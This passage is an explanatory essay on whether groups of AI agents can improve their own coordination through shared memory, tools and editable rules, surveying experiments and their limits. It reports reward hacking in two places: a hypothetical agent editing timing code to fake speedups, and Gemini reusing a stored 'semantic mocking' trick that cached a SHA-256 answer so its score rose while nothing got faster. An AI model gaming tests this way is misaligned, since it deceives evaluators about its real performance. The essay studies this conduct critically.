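# Recursive self-improvement through shared memory and tools: can AI systems improve their own coordination, and how would we know?

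## What it would mean for AI systems to improve their own coordination

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system gets better at improving itself, and the better version then makes the next round of changes. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for most of its history people applied it to a single machine that redesigns itself. A newer version applies it to groups of AI systems that work together. They can save and share what they learn, write tools for later use and change their rules for dividing the work. Some researchers think that each gain could help such a group make the next, possibly without anyone training a better model.

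Companies now pursue self-improving AI openly. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that research labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" do not distinguish between quite different ambitions, from polishing a draft to automating AI research.

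### A team of ten agents

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop so that it can plan, use tools and act over many steps. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a harness. The model's unaided abilities depend on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The harness is everything around the model, including prompts, code, memory and tools. Changing the weights takes a training run, but an agent can change the harness with a text editor.

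Suppose ten agents, all running the same model, are assigned to tune the code that trains a small language model, so that the small model reaches a set quality sooner. Andrej Karpathy's project autoresearch does this with one agent, which proposes a change to the code, trains for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the trained model's error on unseen text falls. According to a 2026 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the agent ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, Karpathy's small training project, and found about 20 changes that carried over. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

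A team of ten agents needs a way to keep one agent from repeating an experiment that already failed for another. It therefore gets a shared memory, a lasting store of notes, results and code that all ten can read and write. About 680 of those 700 experiments failed, and a record of them may be more useful to a newcomer than a record of the 20 successes. The agents also write skill files, which explain how to do a task, such as telling a real drop in error from noise. An agent reads the file when it does the task, and other agents can copy and revise it. Coordination rules settle who works on what, who sees which results and whose results the team accepts. For example, a rule might require a second agent to reproduce any gain before it is added to the shared memory. The shared memory, skill files and coordination rules are all part of the harness, and the agents can rewrite them without changing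 any model weights.

### Four kinds of improvement

Liu and colleagues write one step of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the target, the thing that changes. Φ is the feedback, such as test results or a person's comments. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The subscript k counts versions. Most confusion about self-improvement comes from not specifying X.

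Suppose a team of AI agents is tuning a training program, and after 20 accepted changes the program finishes in 1.80 hours. The team has produced a better answer, but if it saved nothing else, it will start on the next program exactly as it started on this one. Liu and colleagues therefore list autoresearch among the systems that change only their outputs, even though its output is code for training AI. That seems right as long as the small model the program trains never becomes part of the team. If the tuned program were used to train a replacement for the agents, the better answer would also change the system.

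Now let X be the harness. The agents make a lasting improvement to the system by saving their list of dead ends and their skill file about noise. On the next program, they find an 11% gain in 400 experiments instead of the 700 they needed before.

X can also be the improver itself, which here means the process that changes the team, not the team's work of tuning programs. Suppose the agents at first revise their coordination rules by a vote after each job. Later they switch to a trial in which half the team works under the old rule for a day, half works under the new one, and the team keeps the better rule. If trials lead to better rules than votes did, the team has a better improver. Recursive self-improvement begins when that better improver makes the next changes, including changes to itself.

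Improvement accelerates when each further gain of a given size takes less time than the last. For example, the first 10% cut in training time might take the team a week, the next 10% five days, and the one after that three. A better improver does not guarantee this. As Liu and colleagues note, a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, since testing may get slower and the easy improvements may already have been made. Acceleration can also happen with no change in the improver, if someone keeps doubling the number of chips.

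People most often confuse a lasting improvement with a better improver, because the two look the same on a graph. If the improver I is fixed, the same voting procedure can turn team X₀ into X₁, then X₁ into X₂, and so on for ten rounds, with each version scoring higher on fresh programs than the one before. The score rises ten times, but the improver hasn't changed. A rising score therefore shows at most that the system has improved in a lasting way. Even an accelerating rise doesn't show that the improver is getting better, since a new model or a larger budget could also cause it. A flattening curve doesn't rule out recursion either, because the improver may be getting better while further gains become harder at a faster rate.

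The comparison therefore has to be between improvers. The original improver revises one copy of a team, and the changed improver revises another copy that starts in the same state, with the same budget. The two revised teams are then compared on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing the changes. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers robots, likewise requires the changed process to make the next improvement better than a frozen copy of the old process does. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also bases its distinction on the effect of a change on later update procedures.

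The held-out test also guards against reward hacking, which is raising a score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure. For example, an agent that can edit the timing code in the training program could make it report a shorter time without making training any faster.

The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines recursion more strictly, requiring the system to also make its own tests harder while remaining unable to cheat them. No public system does that. The two definitions partly overlap, since evaluating changes is one of the improver's four jobs and a system that got better at testing would count under both. But a team that gets steadily better at finding changes while outsiders own the test would count as recursive only under Liu and colleagues' definition. Their definition is more useful for measurement, because comparing two improvers requires an outside test.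 Still, the blog post is right that such a team can improve only so far, because once its members pass every test they have, they can no longer tell a good change from a useless one.

### Where the idea comes from

Good, a statistician, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people could, and its successors would do the same. He called the result an intelligence explosion. The definition now in common use came from Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2000s. As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, self-improvement is recursive when it expands the capacity to improve and does not merely raise performance on tasks. Neither version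 requires one program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states explicitly that the improvement loop can run through a research arrangement of agents, people, automated tests and computers.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gave self-improvement its strictest mathematical form. A Gödel machine starts with ordinary problem-solving code and a proof searcher. The searcher works through pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs, looking for a proof that making the paired rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Utility covers all reward over the machine's remaining lifetime and takes into account the computing resources used. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher, so in the notation above, I is part of X.

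A rewrite that meets the standard of proof is also better than waiting, because the value of leaving the code alone already includes any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that this limits what a realistic machine, with little time and memory, can use. The ten agents will never prove that a new coordination rule helps. They have to rely on trial runs, which are noisy and sometimes open to cheating. They can therefore adopt far more changes than a Gödel machine could, but with a far weaker guarantee that the changes are good.

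Unlike Good and Schmidhuber, Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, wrote about coordination, though in organisations of people. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2002) separates three activities. Activity A is an organisation's main work, B improves how it does A, and C improves how it does B. For the ten agents, A is tuning programs, B is revising their notes, tools and rules, and C is working out better ways to revise them. Engelbart argued that returns on B eventually fall off, while an investment in C multiplies through B and again through A, "a kind of compound return on investment in innovation". He wanted to start by building what could fairly be called a shared memory, a repository of knowledge that everyone involved could read, write to and link together.

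*Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century* (Engelbart and Engelbart, 1991) explains why improving coordination in particular might make further improvement easier. It observes that A, B and C all draw on the same few abilities: identifying needs, planning and deploying solutions, and absorbing lessons. An organisation that improves these abilities improves both its main work and its capacity for improvement. The paper lists version-control slips and lapses in project "memory", such as forgetting why a design came out as it did, among the consequences of doing these things badly. Unlike a faster routine for multiplying matrices, a record of why the agents dropped each experiment would help them both tune programs faster and see which of their own rules keeps failing.

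Engelbart proposed that the returns would compound, but he had not measured whether they did. His 2002 examples, including the early Internet and industry-wide quality programmes, show that shared investments can bring large benefits, but not that those benefits compound. He dated the A-B-C scheme to 1962, and in 2002 he was still asking people to invest in it.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply a similar view to AI. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new social units: larger groups of primates, then language, which let knowledge build up without each person having to rediscover it, then writing, law and bureaucracy. Agents can already copy themselves, give the copies subtasks and recombine the results. So Evans and colleagues expect the next jump to come from societies of agents and people, and they think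 the picture of one vast mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They want as much effort to go into "agent institutions" as into agents. Their model is the courtroom, which works through defined roles regardless of who fills them.

The argument is mostly by analogy. The cited experiment tested single reasoning models, which did better on hard problems by simulating a debate among several viewpoints. It did not track any group of agents over time. The historical cases also mix two causes, organisation and size, because societies that organised themselves better often grew larger as well. Separating the two matters a great deal for AI, because anyone with a budget can add more agents, and a gain that comes from numbers alone is not evidence that agents can improve their coordination.

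### The argument in five premises

The claim that a group of agents could improve itself at a compounding rate, and that this would change how AI develops, depends on five premises.

1. Agents can keep what they learn and pass it on to other agents.
2. Sharing makes a group better than the same agents working apart at matched cost, when both sides spend the same total on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), computing and testing.
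3. The group can revise its tools and coordination rules, and the revised group is better at making the next revision.
4. The gains outrun the rising difficulty of finding more of them and the limits on computing power.
5. This happens in real AI research, as well as in small tests with quick and clean scores.

Premise 2 depends on a comparison "at matched cost". In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) count every token that every agent spends, including the search that first produced a skill which others later copied. They compare the group with an equal number of agents that also search in parallel but cannot observe one another, so the number of agents cannot explain an advantage. They use the term "recursive social improvement" when a group passes this test and its agents also build on one another's skills, with one agent revising a skill and another copying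 it and revising it again. This standard is demanding, but it covers only premises 1 and 2, because a group could meet it without changing how its agents decide what to copy and revise. There is less evidence for premise 3. Liu and colleagues reviewed about ten recent systems in which groups of agents evolve together, and concluded that researchers have not sufficiently explored whether the gains build up into a stronger collective improver.

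The strong conclusion requires all five premises. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all five together about a 33% chance. Cases where only some of the premises hold are also interesting, and some of them look a lot like success.

If agents can pass on what they learn but do no better than agents that don't share, given the same budget, their shared memory works as a library. New agents save time by reading it, but ten agents working independently would do equally well, and perhaps better, because agents that all copy the first decent idea stop looking for a better one.

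Suppose sharing memory and tools lets ten agents do the work of thirteen but makes the group no better at revising itself. People would pay for that gain, but it would happen only once. A year later, the ten agents would still do the work of thirteen unless people had redesigned the team or given it a better model.

Recursive self-improvement can also happen without coordination. An agent working alone might rewrite its own harness and get better at rewriting it.

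A group can also be recursive and still improve by less each round. Suppose its first revision makes it 10% more productive, the second adds 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. If the old improver would have added only 4% at the second revision, the new one is better and premise 3 holds. Yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many rounds the group completes. Premise 4 rules out this pattern, but no experiment on a single round can establish premise 4.

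Any improvement may also be limited to small training programs. A five-minute experiment that produces a single number is close to ideal for agents, but much of AI research involves long training runs, waits for chips and results that experts interpret differently. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of a whole research system, includes a delay before a gain in ability speeds up research and a fraction of the gain that is lost along the way. A team could become twice as good at tuning without finishing the next model much sooner.

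Finally, AI research could speed up enormously even if premises 2 and 3 were false. Companies could buy more chips, train better models and put them into every agent they run, so that each new model improves every team at once. In that case, the company would be making the improvements, using its staff and capital. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that groups of agents are improving their own coordination.

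## How agents improve through memory, tools and working rules

Finishing a task doesn't change a language model's weights, and the text it worked through is lost when the session ends. An agent can carry something over to the next task only if its harness saves it and later puts it back into the model's context. Premise 1 is that agents can do this for themselves and for each other. Experiments mostly support it, but the gains differ widely between models, and some stored lessons do harm.

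### From a failed run to a stored lesson

The memory loop has five steps: record a run, extract a lesson, store it with its conditions, retrieve it when it applies, and revise or delete it when it stops being true. Suppose one of the ten agents doubles the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the small model's weights. Training diverges, meaning the error grows until the run is worthless. Over six failed runs, the agent works out that the higher rate is fine if the program builds up to it gradually at the start.

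The harness has a record of all six runs, with their settings and error curves, and the agent extracts a lesson from it. The lesson has to give the model size and say that a slow start fixes the problem, because "Don't double the learning rate" alone would discourage every later agent from making a change that works. The harness retrieves the lesson when another agent drafts a change to the learning rate. If the team later adopts a training method that tolerates the higher rate from the first step, an agent has to revise or delete the lesson, or others will keep working around a problem that no longer exists.

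Suppose each run costs $1 in chip time and tokens. The first agent spends 50 cents on writing the lesson and $2 on two runs that check it. A second agent pays one cent to read it and avoids the same six failed runs, so the team is $3.49 better off. Every further agent that would have made the same mistake saves $5.99, because the team pays for the writing and checking only once. But an agent that never touches the learning rate spends the cent without benefit. If the memory holds 500 lessons and the harness loads them all, each agent spends $5 on reading before it starts, which is most of the $6 that the one useful lesson saves.

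### From repeated work to a tool

The tool loop starts when an agent notices that it keeps doing the same work, such as pulling error curves out of log files. It writes a function for the job, tests it on old logs where it knows the right answer, and adds it to a library with a short description. Later agents call the function instead of rewriting it. Unlike a note, a function does the same thing every time, and a test can catch a broken one before others use it.

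Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, popularized saving working routines as code and building harder routines out of simpler ones. Newer systems also write tools for changing their own harness. In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents edited their own code, and each recorded the difficulties it had in reading the code, changing it and checking the result. Later agents built tools to deal with those difficulties. Some of the tools were useful on ordinary tasks, and one, which read the records of earlier runs, helped with further self-editing. Such a tool makes agents slightly better at improving themselves, but it's still unclear how often independent searches would produce one.

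Tools can also come from a stronger model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the harness of a weaker model, LongCat-2.0, over four rounds, using three tasks on making software faster. One addition was a script that stops the agent after every five saved changes and prompts it to consider whether it is stuck and should try a bigger change. On one task the agent then stopped refining its Python code and rewrote it in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

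The average gain was 0.12 on those three tasks, 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, and 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used the same harness. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. LongCat-2.0 did not improve itself in this experiment, because the better model did the diagnosing.

### Repairing the part that failed

When a run fails, it is often unclear which part of the memory to change. The agent may have lacked the right skill, or it may have had the skill and never retrieved it. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, built a system called Recuris around this problem. Its memory has four editable parts:

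- a library of skills
- a format for the running list of goals in the current task
- rules for when a skill enters the model's context
- checkers, which mark a goal as done only when a tool's output confirms it

In one test case, a customer asked to return three items and exchange an e-reader. An ordinary agent agreed to both requests but ended the conversation without carrying out either. The Recuris agent kept both goals open until the receipts came back.

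After a batch of failed runs, a separate agent reads the records, decides which parts caused the failures and patches only those parts. To test this diagnosis, Yu and colleagues planted faults in three of the four parts. A judge told only whether the run succeeded identified the faulty part 13.0% of the time, worse than the 33.3% it would have scored by always naming the same part. Its accuracy rose to 37.0% with the plain transcript and 64.8% with Recuris's structured record. The record helps because a skill that the harness failed to retrieve doesn't appear in a transcript.

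The main held-out test used 114 retail customer-service tasks. Recuris learned from failures on 16 of them, used 12 to decide whether to accept a patch, and did not use the other 86 until the end. With the starting memory, the agent succeeded in 54.1% of attempts on those 86. In the best run, one round of patches raised this to 64.5% and a second to 71.5%, but later rounds lost much of the gain and the run finished at 63.4%. Nobody could have identified the 71.5% peak without looking at the test scores, so the final gain of about 9 points is a better guide to what a user would get by leaving the loop running.

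The acceptance check was too noisy to judge changes reliably, because it used so few tasks that two runs of an unchanged memory could differ by more than ten points. In two other runs the check rejected every candidate, yet the best of those candidates later scored 66.0% and 64.8% on the 86 tasks. When Yu and colleagues ran the loop without enforcing the check, all three resulting memories gained at least 14.5 points. A held-out check protects against bad changes only if it has enough tasks to distinguish them from good ones, and otherwise it mostly rejects good changes.

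Most of the gain came from keeping track of unfinished work, and the stored skills added little on their own. On all 114 tasks, the agent scored 58.1% with no added memory and 60.1% with only the skill library, a difference that could easily be chance. It scored 82.0% with only goal tracking and 83.6% with both. When the harness loaded every skill on every turn, the agent scored only 65.6% and used 46% more tokens per solved task than with the full system, so the skills were of little use unless they were loaded at the right moment.

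Gains from retries can also look like learning. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, an ordinary agent solved 30 of 87 tasks on the first attempt. Recuris solved 53 with four attempts per task and memory updates between them, but four attempts with a memory that never changed solved 51.

The most relevant result for premise 1 is that the memory also helped other models. Recuris built its retail memory from the failures of one model, Doubao-2.0-Pro. The same memory, loaded unchanged, raised Claude Opus 5 from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3% to 76.1%. Qwen3.6-35B barely improved, from 78.2% to 78.5%.

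Recuris rarely carries out the last step of the memory loop, which is cleaning up stored skills. Eight accepted patches added 51 skills, revised two and deleted none, and 17 pairs of near-duplicates remained. The clutter did no visible harm at this size, but a team that ran for a year would need to delete some skills.

### What retained experience is worth

A longer run gives an agent more chances to get lucky, so a rising score doesn't by itself show that the agent is learning. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 day-long tasks from ByteDance's research group Seed, includes a test that separates learning from luck. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 17 of the tasks for 12 hours, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 out of 100, and the separate attempts scored 36.1.

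The continuous run also kept its half-finished solution, so some of the 6.9 points may come from that rather than from anything the agent learned. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues restarted the agent about halfway through a run with its current solution but without its conversation, notes or code comments. They then compared the next version it saved with the next version from an agent that had kept everything.

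Across 32 tasks, six of the seven models scored higher with their experience than without it, with gains ranging from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seventh, Kimi-K2.7-Code, lost 0.013 on average because it sometimes saved incomplete work that scored zero. The stronger models seemed to need their notes less, perhaps because they could work out a good next step from the solution alone.

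Learning within a run slows down. Over all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. *EdgeBench* fits such curves closely with the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where S(t) is the best score by time t, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the climb is. The proposed explanation is that each solved part of a task helps the agent solve others, so progress depends both on how much it has already solved and on how much is left. If x is the solved share, x grows in proportion to x(1 − x) for each proportional increase in time. Early successes therefore do help to produce later ones, but only until the task runs out of parts to solve.

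Notes don't fully replace keeping the history in context. On 42 tasks, a version of Opus 4.8 with a million-token context window beat one with a 200,000-token window by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve, even though both could keep files.

A harder test is whether experience from one task helps with a different one. Li and colleagues had each model write a short file of lessons from its best run on a source task, then attempt other tasks of the same kind with only that file. Over 19 target tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.093 and GPT-5.5 gained 0.063. Claude Opus 4.7 changed by only 0.001, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.017.

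These gains are probably overstated. Li and colleagues chose the 19 tasks because the models' first scores left room for improvement, and also used those scores as the baseline. Scores on tasks chosen this way tend to rise on a second try even without help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain is still fairly convincing because it has a clear cause. The model had lessons about checking constraints, verifying its work and undoing bad changes, and its zero-scoring runs fell from 13 out of 57 to none.

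Other lessons misled the models. Opus 4.7 had learned on one task that storing answers for reuse helps, and it spent six rounds applying this to a task where almost every input was new, so storing answers only added work. Gemini had saved a reward hack to memory, which it called "semantic mocking", and reused it on a new task about speeding up SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting data. It computed the answer during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62, but the function got no faster.

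Lessons also didn't pass easily between models. Those that GLM-5.2 wrote for itself did not help LongCat-2.0, and GLM-5.2 lost its gains when it used LongCat-2.0's lessons. The Recuris result was quite different. One possible reason is that Recuris ties skills and checks to particular moments in a task, while a general file of advice leaves each model to work out when the advice applies.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) tested agents in fresh sessions, on held-out tasks, with only the notes and tools they had made for themselves. The agents that benefited least had often stored relevant material but failed to use it, so saving more would not have helped them.

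### When agents can edit the rules they work by

Agents can edit coordination rules as they would a skill file, because the rules are text or code in the harness, but they may not follow the new rules. *Worse Together* (2026) studied agents that each represented a different person in a shared food order. House rules told them to message another person's agent before changing that person's items. For teams of Claude Opus 5 agents, the rules raised the share of requests that survived to the final order from 44% to 58%, but a team with a coordinator reached 88%. Even with the rules, more than 90% of the changes to other people's items came before any message.

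In *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrite their own code, including their tools and the order in which they work. In each round, two parent agents pool their past code changes, a failed attempt at a task, the logs and the result. Each then uses the whole pool to produce a revised version of itself. The comparison system, based on the Darwin Gödel Machine, produces the same number of agents, but each sees only its own history.

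On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the best agent from the sharing group solved 71.0% and the best from the isolated system 56.7%. Each method cost about $13,000 to run on this benchmark. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the agents evolved on 10 tasks and were then tested on 50 others, where the scores were 88.3% and 68.3% respectively. Weng and colleagues also traced how sharing helped, and found that of nine useful tools that emerged during the search, the best sharing agent had eight and the best isolated agent five. The other four also existed in the isolated system, but in branches its best agent had no access to.

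Both systems switched to a stronger model partway through, so the switch cannot explain the gap between them, but it does explain part of the sharing group's rise from 20.0% to 71.0%. The agents could not change how they coordinated, because people fixed the group size, the formula for choosing parents, the models and the rule that both parents see everything. The experiment shows that agents can improve their harnesses under a good sharing rule that people wrote for them.

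*Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta-Team, a system whose agents can change their own coordination rules. The agents review each task together and can revise their own instructions and skills, the profiles they keep of one another, and the team itself. For example, they can add or remove roles, or rewrite a shared "constitution" for how the team makes decisions. People chose the model and the three-level review procedure, and the agents can't change either. In the notation of the first section, the coordination rules are part of X, and I stays the same.

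The team learned from about 20 tasks per benchmark and was then tested on others. With its revisions, it averaged 62.7 across nine sets of tasks. The original team, which people had designed, averaged 56.1, slightly below the 56.8 of a single agent. In one case, a team that had practised on long documents added two workers, which then helped it with documents more than twice as long.

Most of the gain did not come from the coordination rules, though. Hao and colleagues switched off one kind of revision at a time on two of the nine sets:

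| Version of Meta-Team | Software tasks (Ansible) | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| No revisions | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| All three kinds | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| Without changes to individual agents | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| Without changes to teammate profiles | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| Without changes to the team | 51.9 | 52.1 |

Without the team-level changes, scores fell by 2.0 points on the software tasks and 3.7 on the reports. They fell further without the changes to individual agents, by 5.4 and 7.9 points respectively. On the reports, a team that could revise its rules and profiles but not its members' habits did worse than one that had revised nothing.

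An independent test was less favourable. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) built on Meta-Team's loop and tried it with different mixes of weak and strong models, three ways of learning and three kinds of task. When the team adopted every agent's proposals unless a check found clear harm, learning added at most 4.3 points in 23 of 27 settings, and it lowered the score in 11 of those 23. Changing who could propose rules and who decided on them often gave much better results.

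In one team of equally strong agents working on large codebases, only the chair could change the rules. It added a rule that the planner should write the code itself, and it removed the developer. The team's score rose from 63.0 to 87.2, while the average number of model calls per task fell from 73 to 18. The team had improved by eliminating most of the coordination between its agents. The planner's earlier time in the team still seems to have helped, because the same model learning alone reached only 74.4.

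In another arrangement, the agent with the highest score became the chair. On web research tasks, this rule put a strong agent in charge of weaker ones, and the score was 74.2, compared with 51.7 without the rule. On questions about documents, it put a weak agent in charge, and the score was 15.1, compared with 21.5 without the rule. Hwang and colleagues ran the learning process only once for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to luck. Their setup also favoured small teams, because each task had a 15-minute limit and busy teams could slow down the shared chips. Still, the results suggest that a team needs a reliable way to judge its members before it can safely let them rewrite its rules.

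### What memory cannot do while the weights stay fixed

A written procedure is useful only to a model that can carry it out. On SkillFlow, a set of office and data-processing tasks, the memory from Recuris raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 42.2% to 58.7%. The much smaller Granite-4.1-3B scored 0.3% without the memory and 0.0% with it.

Better models also learn more from the same amount of experience. *EdgeBench* compared models on 18 tasks where they all started from about the same score. On average, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much from two hours of work as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. These experiments provide no evidence that an older model could have matched that improvement by keeping better notes.

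The usual reply is that a company can update the weights by training the model on what its agents have learned. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the weights as slower but more stable, and changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse. A team could therefore try out lessons in its notes and save the lasting ones for the next training run, so that the model no longer has to find and read them each time.

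Several methods already do something like this. Liu and colleagues describe systems that generate many solutions and train on the good ones. Other methods train the model to manage its memory, including when to store, update or retrieve a note, which might help the agents that never reuse what they save. In *EDGE* (2026), a model practises household and shopping tasks with access to stored experience, while training gradually builds that experience into its weights. The model is then tested without the stored experience.

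The reply is good, but training changes who does the improving. A training run needs chips and access to the weights, which a company normally controls. Mistakes also become harder to undo. Anyone who spots Gemini's trick in a file of lessons can delete it, which isn't possible once the trick is in the weights. Training also makes it harder to tell where a gain came from. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that crediting a gain to coordination requires comparisons that separate the effect of coordination from the effects of extra computation and model updates.

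## Whether agents that share do better than agents working apart

Most demonstrations of agent teams can't test premise 2, that agents that share do better than agents working apart with the same total budget, because they compare a team with one agent on a smaller budget. The team may win only because it makes more attempts.

### Counting every token

Jha and colleagues turned the premise into something an experiment can measure. They take a group's performance, J, to be the average reward its agents can expect from the skills they are using. They then measure how far a sharing group is ahead of an equal number of isolated agents once each side has spent C tokens:

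ΔJ(C) = J(sharing; C) − J(apart; C)

They call this difference the social advantage at matched cost.

Suppose one of the ten agents uses 100,000 tokens to find a better way to tell a real drop in error from noise, and the other nine use 1,000 tokens each to copy its skill file. Across all ten agents, that averages 10,900 tokens each. If an agent working alone could usually find an equally good method with 8,000 tokens, the group would have used fewer tokens by not sharing. Counting only the copiers' tokens would make sharing look more efficient than working alone, because it leaves out the 100,000 tokens used to find the method.

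Dividing reward by tokens can also mislead. Jha and colleagues give the example of two students. One studies alone and would score 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. The other learns from a friend, scores 80% after five hours and stops. Learning from a friend looks almost twice as good in points per hour, but only because that student stopped early. Both students had reached 80% at five hours.

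### Ten agents and 25 slot machines

The first experiment used a multi-armed bandit game with 25 slot-machine arms. Each arm's payouts vary around a different average, which a player learns by pulling the arm. Ten agents played for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could look at which arm another agent had just pulled and what that arm had paid, then pull an arm itself. It had 4,096 tokens for both steps. Unused tokens expired, and an agent that ran out before pulling earned nothing.

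To check that watching others could help in this game, Jha and colleagues ran a simple algorithm with no language model. It pulls the arm with the highest estimated payout plus a bonus that is larger for arms it has tried less often. A social version uses the same rule to choose whom to learn from. Over 100 rounds, each social player earned 25.7 more than a solo player, or about 0.26 per round, mostly because it found the good arms sooner.

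In tests of three language models, agents showed no clear gain from being able to watch one another. They earned less reward per token than isolated agents, by 30% with Qwen3-14B, 42% with Ministral-3-14B and 52% with GPT-OSS-20B. Only the GPT-OSS difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When token use was matched, agents that could watch one another earned 0.14 more reward per round than isolated agents with Qwen, 0.37 more with Ministral and 1.24 less with GPT-OSS, but none of these differences was significant.

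These results count against GPT-OSS but are inconclusive for Qwen and Ministral. By the paper's rule of thumb, eight runs can reliably detect only differences of at least about 3.2 standard errors, or roughly one unit of reward per round for Qwen. The simple algorithm gained about a quarter of that from using its peers, so the experiment would probably have missed a gain of the same size by Qwen.

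The agents usually copied good arms. When a GPT-OSS agent that had found arms of its own copied another, the copied arm was better than its own best one 93% of the time. But the agents crowded onto the first good arms any of them found and stopped trying the rest. Some also thought for so long about whom to watch that they ran out of tokens. Qwen agents completed a pull in 98% of rounds when isolated and in 81% when they could watch others.

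### Why copying can help the copier and not the group

An anthropologist described the crowding problem long before language models existed. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species called the snerdwump, which lives in an environment that sometimes changes. A snerdwump can work out the right behaviour for itself, at some cost, or copy a random member of the previous generation. If copying is free, the two strategies bring these gains:

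working it out: b(1 − c)

copying: b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Here b is the benefit of behaving correctly, c is the share of that benefit lost in working out what is correct, u is the chance of an environmental disturbance in each generation, and p is the share of the population that copies.

Suppose b is 10, c is 0.5 and u is 0.1. A snerdwump that works things out gains 5. The first copier gains 9, because it almost always copies someone who recently worked things out. As copying spreads, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information gets older. When eight in nine copy, a copier also gains 5, and if any more copy, copying becomes worse than working things out. Natural selection therefore keeps the share of copiers at eight in nine, where the whole population averages 5, the same as if nobody copied.

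This result depends on everyone being free to copy. With the same numbers, if only half the population copies, the copiers gain about 8.2 and the average is about 6.6. Sharing then raises the average, but any snerdwump still working things out could gain by switching to copying, so the improvement lasts only if something prevents the switch. Smarter copying can also raise the average. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, studied a "critical social learner", which copies first and works things out for itself only when copying fails. *Model 18*, a tutorial that recreates the snerdwump result, also presents a learning strategy that raises the population's average.

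The arms in the main bandit game never changed, so copied information didn't go out of date. The problem was too little exploration, since every agent that copied left more of the 25 arms untried. In another version with effectively unlimited arms, GPT-OSS agents that could watch one another found fewer arms themselves but seemed to earn 0.82 more per round than agents that couldn't. When the payouts changed every 25 rounds, this advantage shrank to 0.05, much as Rogers would have predicted.

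If too little scouting were the whole problem, forcing agents to scout should fix it. Jha and colleagues tried this. In a random 15% of turns, they blocked observation and made the agent pull an arm it had neither tried nor seen. In a separate test, they reserved half of each round's tokens for the pull. They applied both rules to the isolated agents as well, to keep the comparison fair.

Each rule fixed the problem it targeted. Forced scouting widened the range of arms that GPT-OSS agents used, and the reserve raised the share of rounds in which Qwen agents completed a pull by 19.5 percentage points. Neither rule gave sharing agents a reliable lead over isolated ones. With Ministral, forced scouting added 1.03 reward per round for isolated agents but only 0.33 for agents that could watch others and also had to think about them. Those agents failed to complete a pull in more rounds than before.

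### When agents can revise what they copy

Agents in the bandit game can copy an arm but can't improve it, so the game leaves out the main reason to expect gains to compound. Jha and colleagues next let agents write, revise and copy skill files. The task was IFBench, in which every answer has to satisfy several constraints that a program can check. Groups of five agents learned for 49 rounds on 100 practice examples. In each round an agent could revise a skill, retest one, copy a peer's or leave its library alone. The held-out test used 200 other examples and counted an answer as correct only if it met every constraint.

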